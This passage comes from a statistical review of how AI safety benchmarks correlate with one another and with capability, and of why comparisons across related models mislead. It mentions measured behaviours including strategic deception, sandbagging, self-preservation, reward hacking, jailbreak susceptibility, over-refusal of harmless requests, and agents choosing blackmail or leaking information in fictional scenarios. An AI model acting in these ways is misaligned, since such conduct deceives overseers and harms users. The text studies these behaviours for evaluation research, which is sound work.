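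The sycophancy test had a correlation of −0.668 with capability, so it tracked capability about as closely as many of the "capability-like" tests did, but in the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues describe its correlation as low, along with MACHIAVELLI's, because they treat any correlation below 0.4 as low. A strong negative correlation still makes two properties hard to separate. The WMDP figure follows almost by definition, since the benchmark takes points away for biology knowledge.

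Two ways of scoring one property can also give opposite verdicts. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it gets 70% of answers right when it states 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of this, splits into two parts. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $p_c$ is the share of answers that are right at that confidence, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_c-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big].$$

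Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. The second part shrinks towards zero when a model gets nearly everything right. When both measures are scored so that higher is better, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955 across language models, while a measure built from the first part alone correlated at 0.201.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues advise repeating the measurements as training techniques change, and point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. Their data show little sign of a separate safety factor. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data to compare nine of the tests whose scores did not rise with capability. Many of these tests correlated very weakly with one another, though three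 jailbreak tests were clearly correlated.

### A general alignment factor

Petrova and Burden got very different results from newer models. They tested 24 models from nine developers, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring every response from 1 to 5, and averaged each model's scores for each of 37 behaviours. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.540, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for the second.

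Chance can't explain a component of that size. It accounts for as much variance as 22 of the 37 behaviours combined, whereas the parallel analysis put the upper limit for random data at about five. The other statistics add less than they seem to. The formula above gives a first component of 55% for any 37 tests that correlate at 0.54, so the 60.2% is largely another way of expressing the average correlation. Petrova and Burden also cite an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.978, but alpha rises with the number of tests, and 37 behaviours that correlated at only 0.2 would give an alpha of 0.90.

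Avoiding strategic deception has one of the two highest loadings (0.963), and resisting manipulation has a loading of 0.954. Resistance to sycophancy loads at 0.885 and declining harmful content at 0.663. The lowest loadings are for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), at 0.232, and self-preservation, at −0.113. Nearly every model scored close to the maximum on sandbagging, so the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

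Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, and Petrova and Burden suggest that it may conflict with general alignment. The evidence for this is weak. A loading of −0.113 means that the behaviour shares about 1% of its variance with the factor, and with 24 models a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. The direction is also unclear. They write that models high on the general factor show less self-preservation, but their scoring guide gives 5 points for supporting human control, for instance by wanting to keep a kill switch in place. On that scale, a negative loading would mean that the better-aligned models supported human control slightly less. The safest reading is that self-preservation was unrelated to the factor.

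The general factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many capability benchmarks, across the 19 models that had one. Capability could therefore account statistically for about 52% of the variance in the factor. The sycophancy finding from 2024 also seems to have reversed. Resistance to sycophancy correlates with the factor at 0.885, so if both correlations hold in the same set of models, it must correlate with capability at 0.31 or more, compared with −0.668 in the older models. Developers may have trained newer models against sycophancy, or the tests may measure different things. The older test checked whether a model repeated the user's preferred answer, while the newer one applies pressure over several turns.

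Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor may not be stable, because they had fewer models than behaviours, and that it could come from developers applying similar training to many objectives at once. Their ranking fits this explanation. The top five models all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the bottom nine all have openly available weights. Petrova and Burden think the low ranking of these nine probably reflects less investment in alignment training.

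The factor could also come partly from using Claude as the only judge, because any bias in its scoring would affect all 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 transcripts. Their scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72, and Claude's scores showed almost no bias towards Claude models. Claude's scores also correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating on 50 transcripts. These checks would not detect a bias that all the judges share. However, when people and Claude marked which faults a response contained, they rarely chose the same ones (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). Judge bias would have to cause about half of the variance between models to produce an average correlation of 0.54 by itself, so it probably enlarged the factor without creating it. Correlating one behaviour as scored by Claude with another as scored by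 GPT-5.2 would show how much the bias enlarged it.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more models and fewer tests, running 192 chat models on eight existing benchmarks. They used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the correlations poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

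They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The table lists each factor's benchmarks and how they are scored.

| Factor | Benchmark | Prompts | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | harmful requests | AI judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | harmful requests | fine-tuned AI judge |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | harmful requests | AI judge |
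| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | harmless requests that look harmful | AI judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | questions that invite misconceptions | similarity to reference answers |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | harmful requests | classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | harmful requests | string matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | health requests | string matching |

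The clearest result is that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. Both correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model scores by answering harmless requests. Even a single ability fitted to all eight benchmarks showed this pattern, with HarmBench at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. A model with a high value on that ability is strict but not necessarily safe.

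Truthfulness and refusal strictness correlated at only 0.01, which is good evidence that they are different properties. Individual tests can still be related, however. The truthfulness factor includes Do-Not-Answer, which consists of harmful requests, and TruthfulQA by itself correlated at −0.56 with AHB, one of the refusal tests. Because the 0.01 is an average of quite different relations, it doesn't guarantee that strict models are no less truthful.

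The number of factors is also uncertain. The version of parallel analysis that matches Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' method supports three factors, while another version supports two. When the team fitted all the individual items at once, adding a second ability greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fitting. A third added about half as much improvement, and a fourth added little. Two abilities scored best on one standard criterion that penalises complexity. The team concludes that there are at least two abilities but that it cannot clearly choose between two and three. It also describes the factor names as summaries of loading patterns, "not necessarily validated constructs".

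### Do the factors follow the scoring method?

The factors in the table above may also reflect how the benchmarks are scored, though this is an inference from the study's design and not a claim made in the paper. All four benchmarks in the first factor use a language model as judge, the two in the second use smaller specialised tools, and the two in the third use string matching, which looks for set phrases. AdvBench is closer in content to HarmBench, yet it shares a factor with a health benchmark that is scored the same way.

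String matching could produce this pairing if it missed refusals in unusual wording. A model that declined politely without a stock phrase such as "I cannot" would get the wrong score on both benchmarks. The pairing could also be a coincidence, since randomly dividing eight benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would pair the two string-matched ones one time in 14.

The appendices test whether the two-stage analysis distorted the result, how many factors to keep, and whether the two-parameter formula was the right choice. All of these checks use the same scores, and none rescores a benchmark with a different judge, so a method effect remains possible. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did, which makes a method effect more plausible.

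Scoring method is unlikely to explain everything. Contextual harm and refusal strictness correlate at 0.65 although their benchmarks use different scoring methods, so they must have something else in common. The opposition between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard also makes sense without judge error. A judge that mistook hesitant answers for refusals would strengthen it by raising HarmBench scores and lowering OR-Bench-Hard scores, but correlations as large as −0.7 would require many such mistakes. The contextual harm factor is more doubtful. Someone could test it without rerunning any model by scoring the saved AdvBench responses with the HarmBench judge. If AdvBench joined the refusal factor, the contextual harm factor would mostly have been a product of string matching.

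### Refusal across kinds of harm

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined whether refusal is one property or several, since a model might be strict about weapons and lax about fraud. They used harmful prompts in 18 categories and ten languages. Models that refused one kind of harmful request more often than other models tended to refuse the other kinds more often too. The first factor was 7.37 times as large as the second, well above the ratio of 3 that they required before treating refusal as one-dimensional.

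On a second dataset the ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. Their 61 "models" are really 16 underlying models from five families, most run at several settings. GPT-5.2 did most of the judging, but Claude and Gemini judges agreed well with it on a sample.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, but their factor analysis can't establish this because it compares models with one another. A developer who trained a model equally hard on all 18 categories would produce the same pattern even if the model handled each category separately. They also cite research on models' internal activations, which is more direct evidence about mechanisms.

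### One developer's models

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment tests. The tests cover deception, sycophancy, factual accuracy and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task). The average rank correlation between tests was 0.107. When the team shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, the average almost always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is weak but larger than chance would produce.

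The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, against 15.3% to 20.8% for the shuffled scores. This is more than would be expected if weak correlations were spread evenly over all 33 tests, and the individual correlations show some clusters. Two sycophancy tests agreed strongly, as did two tests of whether a model recognises that it lacks the information to answer. Two tests labelled as reward-hacking tests did not agree.

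Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how well the common signal predicted results on a test that had been left out. They left out one test at a time, calculated the first component from the other 32, and used it to rank the models on the missing test. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.288 on average. After they removed the part of each score that correlated with performance on three science, mathematics and coding tests, this correlation fell to 0.165. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.107 to 0.063, but the first component still explained 28.8% of the variance. Capability therefore accounted for only part of the common signal. They limit their conclusion to this small set of OpenAI models.

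### Why the answers differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 capability tests, compared with many safety tests | each test's own metric | safety tests correlate with capability at anything from −0.88 to 0.89 |
| Petrova and Burden | 24, from nine developers | 37 behaviours | one AI judge | first component 60.2%, average correlation 0.540 |
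| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134, from many developers | 8 benchmarks | each benchmark's own method | one factor 47%, three factors 77% |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 13, all from OpenAI | 33 tests | many different graders | first component 28.2%, average correlation 0.107 |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because they depend on the number of tests and models and on the noise in each score. Zhang and colleagues simulated responses that had exactly one underlying factor. The first component explained only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, but 73% with ten. A study of single responses could therefore easily report many factors when averaging several responses would have shown one.

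The choice of models is probably the main reason for the gap between 0.540 and 0.107. Petrova and Burden compared models from companies that spend very different amounts on alignment, and those differences raise or lower many scores together. OpenAI's models differ much less in this way. Similarly, in the invented table of eight models, the correlation disappears among models with the same amount of post-training. Scoring may also contribute, since the OpenAI study used many graders and Petrova and Burden used one. Running the 37 behaviours on OpenAI's 13 models would help distinguish the two explanations.

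The choice of tests affects what a general factor means. None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours is dedicated to over-refusal, so their factor might partly reflect general caution, which would count as a fault on OR-Bench-Hard. It probably reflects more than caution, because its highest loadings are on deception and manipulation, and its loading on declining harmful content is much lower.

An average correlation can hide a strong relation between tests, depending on which direction each test is scored. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have an average correlation of −0.18 when higher scores mean better on all three. If OR-Bench-Hard is scored for strictness instead, the average becomes 0.78, with no change in any model's behaviour. Before any reversal, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.10, almost the same as the OpenAI figure, even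 though two of the eight correlate at 0.89. A low average is therefore weak evidence that tests are unrelated. The percentages of variance explained don't have this problem, because reversing a test doesn't change them.

Safety's relation to capability varies just as much. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating in a public popularity ranking. In Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks, models that did better on two knowledge tests were more likely to choose blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safety). A parallel analysis of the audit's own benchmarks found no common factor, but 18 models and five variables are too few to rule one out.

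Together, the four analyses support a common factor among models from different developers, but not the stronger claim that alignment is one property. The factor most likely reflects a mixture of capability, overall investment in post-training, some shared judging and perhaps a general disposition of the model. None of the analyses can show how large each part is. Petrova and Burden suggest that training on one property may improve the others, but if the factor mostly reflects how much work developers put into everything, a model trained only to be more honest would not necessarily protect privacy better. Testing this kind of transfer requires training a model, as Jagadeesh and colleagues went on to do, because correlations between finished models cannot establish it.

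## Why a few related models cannot settle the question

Multiple regression can be used to try to separate correlated properties without training any models. The company with the tax-advice assistant could count the complaints about each of 24 models, then use regression to estimate how complaints change with honesty when refusal strictness is held fixed. But many of the 24 models come from the same few developers, so they provide much less information than 24 independent models would.

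### Collinearity

Suppose complaints $y$ depend on honesty $H$ and refusal strictness $R$, both on a standardised scale, and on other things $e$ that are unrelated to either:

$$y = \beta_H H + \beta_R R + e.$$

To estimate $\beta_H$, the regression needs models that differ in honesty but not in refusal. If the two scores correlate at $r$, refusal predicts a share $r^2$ of the variance in honesty, and only the remaining $1-r^2$ is of any use. With $n$ models, and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of $e$, the standard error of the estimate (roughly its typical distance from the true value) is

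$$\text{SE}(\hat\beta_H) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

The variance inflation factor, $1/(1-r^2)$, is the ratio of the estimate's variance to what it would be if honesty and refusal were uncorrelated. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor.

| Correlation between the two scores | Variance inflation factor | Standard error grows by | Models needed to match 24 with uncorrelated scores |
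|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1.4 | 1.2 times | 34 |
| 0.72 | 2.1 | 1.4 times | 50 |
| 0.89 | 4.8 | 2.2 times | 115 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 times | 246 |

The average correlation between behaviours in Petrova and Burden's study, 0.54, causes little difficulty. At a correlation of 0.95, the company would need about ten times as many models, or 246, and that many suitable models may not exist.

Collinearity doesn't bias the estimates, and some quantities can still be estimated precisely. At $r = 0.95$, the standard error of the sum $\beta_H + \beta_R$ is about $1.0\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, while the standard error of the difference $\beta_H - \beta_R$ is about $6.3\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The company could learn quite precisely how many fewer complaints models with high scores on both properties draw, and still have almost no idea which property is responsible.

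With more than two properties, $r^2$ becomes the share of one property's variance that all the others predict together. This share rises as a researcher adds properties and reaches 100% when there are as many properties as models. A regression on all 37 of Petrova and Burden's behaviours would have no unique solution, because they tested only 24 models.

### Uncertainty in the correlations

The correlations themselves are also imprecise. Take the 0.72 between the general alignment factor and capability, which comes from 19 models. Statisticians usually put an interval around a correlation by converting it to

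$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Here $z$ is 0.91 and its standard error is 0.25, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.42 to 1.40. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.88. Capability might therefore account for 16% of the variance in the factor, or for 78%. This calculation also treats the 19 models as unrelated to one another, which is too generous.

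### Controlling for capability

Researchers often want to know whether two safety properties are still related among equally capable models. The partial correlation answers this by removing from both scores whatever a third score predicts:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

In an invented example, two safety scores correlate at 0.54 with each other and at 0.72 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518, so hardly anything remains:

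$$\frac{0.54-0.518}{1-0.518} \approx 0.045.$$

Twenty-four models are too few to conclude that capability explains the whole relationship. The 95% interval around 0.045 runs from about −0.37 to 0.45, so a fairly strong link could remain after accounting for capability.

The calculation also assumes that the capability score is free of error. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences rather than noise. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.8, its correlation with each safety score shrinks from 0.72 to 0.64 (0.72 times the square root of 0.8). The partial correlation then comes out at 0.21, although the true figure is still 0.045. Controlling for the noisy score removes only part of capability's influence, and the rest looks like a direct link between the two safety properties.

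Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that this error can be extremely common in social science, with false positive rates approaching 100% in some of the conditions they examined. Larger samples make the error worse. With 24 models, a partial correlation of 0.21 would be indistinguishable from zero, but with 134 models it would be statistically significant and still mostly spurious.

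They also found that error rates peak at moderate reliability, which is odd, because one would expect the worst control variable to do the most damage. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, a paper on measurement error in epidemiology, traces a similar peak in earlier work to an artefact, using a derivation in which the exposure and the confounder can have different reliabilities. The invented example shows how a peak can arise:

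| Reliability | Partial correlation if only the capability score is noisy | Partial correlation if all three scores are equally noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Adding noise to the control alone steadily increases the spurious correlation that remains between the safety scores. If the scores get noisier too, this remaining correlation eventually shrinks, because the noise weakens the correlation between the scores faster than it weakens the control.

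Researchers can correct for unreliability if they know how large it is. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error along with the relationships between variables. If the 0.72 in the example were the correlation with the noisy score rather than the true one, correcting for a reliability of 0.8 would change the partial correlation from 0.045 to −0.31.

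### Controlling for too much

The opposite mistake is to control for something that one of the properties affects. Suppose truthfulness and refusal strictness are unrelated, and the capability tests include some chemistry questions that strict models decline to answer. Strictness then lowers the capability score, with a correlation of −0.3, say. Truthful models know more, so truthfulness correlates with the same score at 0.8. The partial correlation between truthfulness and strictness is

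$$\frac{0-(0.8)(-0.3)}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.09)}} \approx 0.42,$$

although the two properties have nothing to do with each other. Among models with equal capability scores, the strict ones must know more to make up for the questions they declined, and the extra knowledge makes them more truthful.

Controlling for a correlated property can also hide a real effect. Suppose sycophantic models give bad tax advice because they endorse customers' false claims. Sycophancy then causes harm by making the models less truthful, so it would appear harmless in a regression that holds truthfulness fixed.

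The same three correlations can arise whether capability is a common cause, a consequence or a step in between, so the scores alone can't determine what to control for. Deciding that requires some knowledge of how the models came to have their properties.

### Models as relatives

All these formulas assume that each model is an independent observation, but models from the same family are not. If families have $m$ members each, and scores within a family correlate at $\rho$, the variance of an average score grows by the design effect:

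$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 24 models in families of four and a within-family correlation of $\rho = 0.6$, the design effect is 2.8, so the models provide about as much information as 24/2.8 ≈ 8.6 independent ones.

A value of 0.6 for $\rho$ is plausible. Petrova and Burden list overall scores for 24 models from nine developers, with one to four models each. Calculated from those scores, $\rho$ is about 0.78 and the effective number of models is about nine. For example, the three Claude models score between 4.33 and 4.66 out of 5, and the three Mistral models score between 2.92 and 3.16.

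Relatedness among models usually reduces the effective sample size less for a correlation between two scores than for an average. If the scores are otherwise unrelated, the $\rho$ for their correlation is roughly the product of the $\rho$ values for each score, because shared family can produce a chance correlation only if both scores are similar within families. If each value is 0.6, the product is 0.36 and the 24 models provide about as much information as 11.5 independent ones. Applying the same design effect to the 19 models behind the correlation of 0.72 would widen its interval from 0.39–0.88 to about 0.12–0.94.

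*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) shows how weak the evidence can become when researchers treat each model family as one data point. The study relates a screening score to the outcomes of debates among copies of the same model. When the researchers averaged the models within each of seven families, the rank correlation was 0.89, and it stayed at 0.83 or higher whichever family they left out. It was still 0.77 after they controlled for the models' initial accuracy. But when they tried all 5,040 ways of assigning the seven debate results to the seven families, 8.8% produced a result at least that strong, which misses the usual 5% threshold. A partial correlation of 0.77 would be hard to dismiss with 50 families, but with seven it is only suggestive.

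Francis Galton raised this problem in 1889 about comparisons between cultures, which inherit customs from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours. Linguists and biologists first responded by picking samples of unrelated languages or species. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022) point out in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* that this throws away most of the data and still doesn't achieve full independence. Taking one model from each of Petrova and Burden's nine developers would also throw away data, and a correlation across the remaining nine models would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

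### Trends that reverse within groups

Groups can exaggerate the amount of evidence, and they can also produce an overall trend opposite to the one inside every group, which is called Simpson's paradox. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) contains a real case. The researchers compared a similarity measure for pairs of African languages with how well three language models transferred a skill, recognising names in text, from one language to the other.

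| Model | Correlation between similarity and transfer | Average similarity measure | Average transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 0.60 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R | 0.37 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| All three pooled | −0.18 | | |

Within each model, higher similarity scores went with better transfer. But AfriBERTa had by far the highest average score and the worst average transfer, which made the pooled correlation negative. Here the groups are models and the observations are language pairs, but the same reversal can happen when the groups are model families and the observations are models. For example, honesty and refusal could rise together within every developer's range of models, while the developer with the most honest models had the laxest refusals.

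A trend across groups can also vanish within them without reversing. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examines whether a model's confidence in its answer is related to the faithfulness of its written reasoning, meaning how far the answer depends on that reasoning. The correlation was −0.97 across languages but −0.01 across individual questions in the same language. The paper explains that these results don't conflict, because a cause that operates on whole languages, such as how much the model knows in each one, would produce this combination.

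The invented table of eight models has the same pattern, caused by post-training effort. In real safety scores, a zero correlation within families would be evidence against a direct link between two properties, but it wouldn't show that the correlation between developers arose by chance.

### Calendar time and other confounders

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a framework for sorting out such problems. They start from the experiment a researcher would ideally run: train a model by a given recipe $\psi$, train it again with one change $a$, and compare the outcomes $y$. The effect of the change is

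$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi],$$

where $\varnothing$ means no change. For the largest models this is too expensive, so researchers use substitutes, one of which is to compare models that already exist. König and colleagues judge each substitute by four kinds of validity, adapted from the social sciences:

- *Statistical validity* is whether the estimate is reliable, given the number of models and the noise.
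- *Internal validity* is whether the estimate reflects a causal effect and not just an association.
- *External validity* is whether the effect also holds for the model someone cares about.
- *Construct validity* is whether the change and the outcome under study are the ones in the original question.

Collinearity and small samples threaten statistical validity. König and colleagues regard internal validity as the main weakness of comparisons between existing models. Such comparisons need exchangeability, which means that the models that received a change would have turned out much like the other models if they hadn't received it, and nobody can verify this from the scores alone.

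Calendar time is a prominent reason exchangeability fails. Newer models differ from older ones in architecture, training data and post-training all at once, so things that have changed over the years will correlate with each other. If honesty and refusal each correlated with release date at 0.7, and nothing else connected them, they would correlate with each other at 0.49. Adding release date to a regression helps only partly, because it tends to be collinear with capability and is an imperfect measure of what changed. Adjusting for the changes themselves would be better, but developers often keep the details secret.

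Selective publication can also distort the comparison. König and colleagues cite evidence that some developers test many variants privately and publish only the best score. A high published score then partly reflects how many variants the developer tested.

Pooling model families also creates a problem for external validity. If honesty training raises refusal by 10 points in one family and lowers it by 10 in another, the average effect is zero, which is wrong for both. In Wang, Zou and Wu's sycophancy experiment, the effect on refusal also differed in direction between models, though the difference was smaller.

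### Training every model for the test

Fine-tuning old and new models on the same data can remove a difference between them, even when their original training data is unknown. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined 56 base models, which have had no chat-style post-training. With the same amount of compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data, the gap shrank to half a point on both tests.

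This suggests that the newer models were mainly better prepared for this kind of test, and two further experiments support that explanation. Fine-tuning only some of the older models recreated the gap, at about 9 and 22 points, and fine-tuning all of them removed it. On ARC, a science test where old and new models had performed equally well, rewriting the questions as multiple choice gave the newer models a 12-point lead.

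The same treatment changes how many factors researchers find. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 capability tests. The average agreement between the tests' rankings (Kendall's tau, which also runs from −1 to +1) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and the first principal component then accounted for 86% of the variance. Some of the smaller components in ordinary test scores may therefore reflect how unevenly models were prepared for the tests rather than separate abilities.

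The method is also sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on the same test varied by over 16%. They propose a form of reinforcement learning that uses one labelled example and the test's own unlabelled questions. With this method, accuracy varied by less than 1% in the same comparison.

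Fine-tuning every model first raises a more basic objection for safety properties. It measures how well models learn the task instead of how they behave, which König and colleagues classify as a threat to construct validity. That may be acceptable for mathematics, where a user might adapt a model before using it. But a model's readiness to refuse comes largely from its post-training, so if researchers trained every model to refuse harmful requests and then tested refusal, they would erase most of the differences they set out to compare.

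### Remedies and what they assume

Comparing models only within a family controls for everything its members share, including things that outsiders can't observe. This works only if the remaining differences are not confounded, which is doubtful when the larger and newer members of a family are also the more capable ones. It also leaves little variation to analyze. In Petrova and Burden's overall scores, only about 15% of the variance is within developers. If noise accounted for 5% of the total variance, it would make up about a third of what remained.

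Researchers can reduce the first of these problems by combining methods. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports correlations for each model family, controls separately for model size, and uses permutation tests because the sample is small. This combination still assumes that size captures the important differences within a family.

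Family effects make use of both kinds of variation. The researcher splits each score into an overall average $\mu$, a part $F$ that the whole family shares, and a part $M$ that belongs to the individual model:

$$x_i = \mu + F_{f(i)} + M_i,$$

where $f(i)$ is the family of model $i$. The family parts of two properties can then have one correlation and the individual parts another. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, applied this approach to 1,182 human languages to see whether languages with more speakers have more speech sounds. The ordinary correlation was 0.39. The family-effects model put it at 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them, so someone who had expected a growing population to add sounds to its language would have been misled.

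This simple version assumes that all members of a family are equally closely related, and that relatedness is equally strong in every family. Jäger notes that it treats Spanish as equally close to Greek and Portuguese. Some language models also belong to two families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which Wang and Heckel tested, is a Qwen base model trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. The approach also needs enough families to estimate a correlation across them, and nine developers are very few.

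Resampling by family gives a more realistic margin of error. The researcher draws whole families at random instead of single models, repeats the analysis thousands of times and records how much the result varies. This assumes that the families are independent of one another and numerous enough to represent the wider population of models. With fewer than about ten families, the intervals are often too narrow. Resampling also does not remove confounding. If calendar time produces the correlation in every family, the correlation will appear in every resample.

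Researchers can reduce collinearity by choosing models in which the safety properties don't rise and fall together. Twelve models whose honesty and refusal correlate at 0.3 would give a standard error less than half as large as that from 24 models with a correlation of 0.95, if the scores were equally spread out and the noise was the same. This works only if the chosen models aren't unusual in some other way that affects the outcome. A model that is very honest but refuses almost nothing may come from a small developer with its own training data. Researchers also have to retest the chosen models on new prompts, because some will have looked unusual only through measurement error.

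Ridge regression leaves the sample alone and changes the estimate. It adds a penalty on large coefficients, so that with two properties it minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - b_H H_i - b_R R_i)^2 + \lambda\,(b_H^2 + b_R^2),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Collinear data can otherwise produce a huge positive coefficient for one property and a huge negative one for the other, and the penalty prevents this. The result is often better predictions for new models, provided that their properties correlate in the same way as before. Predicting well and recovering the right coefficients are different goals, however. *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings*, a simulation study of ridge and seven other methods for medical prediction, assesses the two separately.

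Suppose that honesty reduces complaints by one unit per standard deviation, refusal has no effect, and the two correlate at 0.95. With $\lambda$ set to a fifth of the number of models, ridge regression would on average estimate a reduction of 0.55 for honesty and 0.35 for refusal. Its predictions would be nearly right for models in which the two properties remain similarly correlated. But a company that used the coefficients to decide what to train for might make its assistant refuse more, which would not affect complaints.

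## Repeated training runs and successive checkpoints

Researchers who train the models themselves can decide how the models differ. They can train otherwise identical models on different data, so that the data no longer varies with developer or release date. They can also repeat each run to see how much of a difference is due to chance. König and colleagues consider this approach strong on internal and statistical validity. Its main weakness is external validity, because the models are usually small and only larger experiments can show whether a result carries over.

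### One recipe, several models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two models pretrained separately on the same data, then given the same safety training, have the same weaknesses. They started from a public collection of models covering 25 data recipes, each a corpus with its own sources and filtering. Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different seeds, which set the random starting weights and the order of the training text.

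Chang and colleagues then post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models with one billion parameters each. Each run used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers.

Each model answered 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times, and an AI judge marked the refusals. A model's profile is the share of answers to each prompt that were not refusals. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of that share, so the researchers corrected the correlation $r$ between two profiles for noise:

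$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}},$$

where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two profiles, estimated by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

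The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Switching to another pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also switching the recipe lowered it by only 0.032 more. Even unrelated models agree quite well, partly because some prompts are harder for every model to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed much of this shared difficulty from a subset of the prompts, the gap between the first two rows grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

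Repeating a run with the same seed did not reproduce the model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, and the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with the original and with each other. Graphics processors don't always do arithmetic in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences can grow during training. To give two models the same history, a researcher has to start both from the same saved checkpoint.

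### Average scores and the patterns beneath them

The data recipe mattered much more for how often a model failed to refuse. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the average rate (95% interval 12–70%), compared with 32% (16–59%) for the base model within its recipe and 19% (11–37%) for the post-training seed. The intervals are wide, so the order of the three is uncertain.

This doesn't contradict the correlations, because they don't depend on averages. Making a model 10 points more likely to comply with every prompt would raise its average but leave its profile's correlations with other profiles unchanged. A model's average score and its profile can therefore have different causes. A developer who switches to a better corpus may get a model that refuses more often overall, but can't assume it will fail on the same prompts as another model trained on that corpus.

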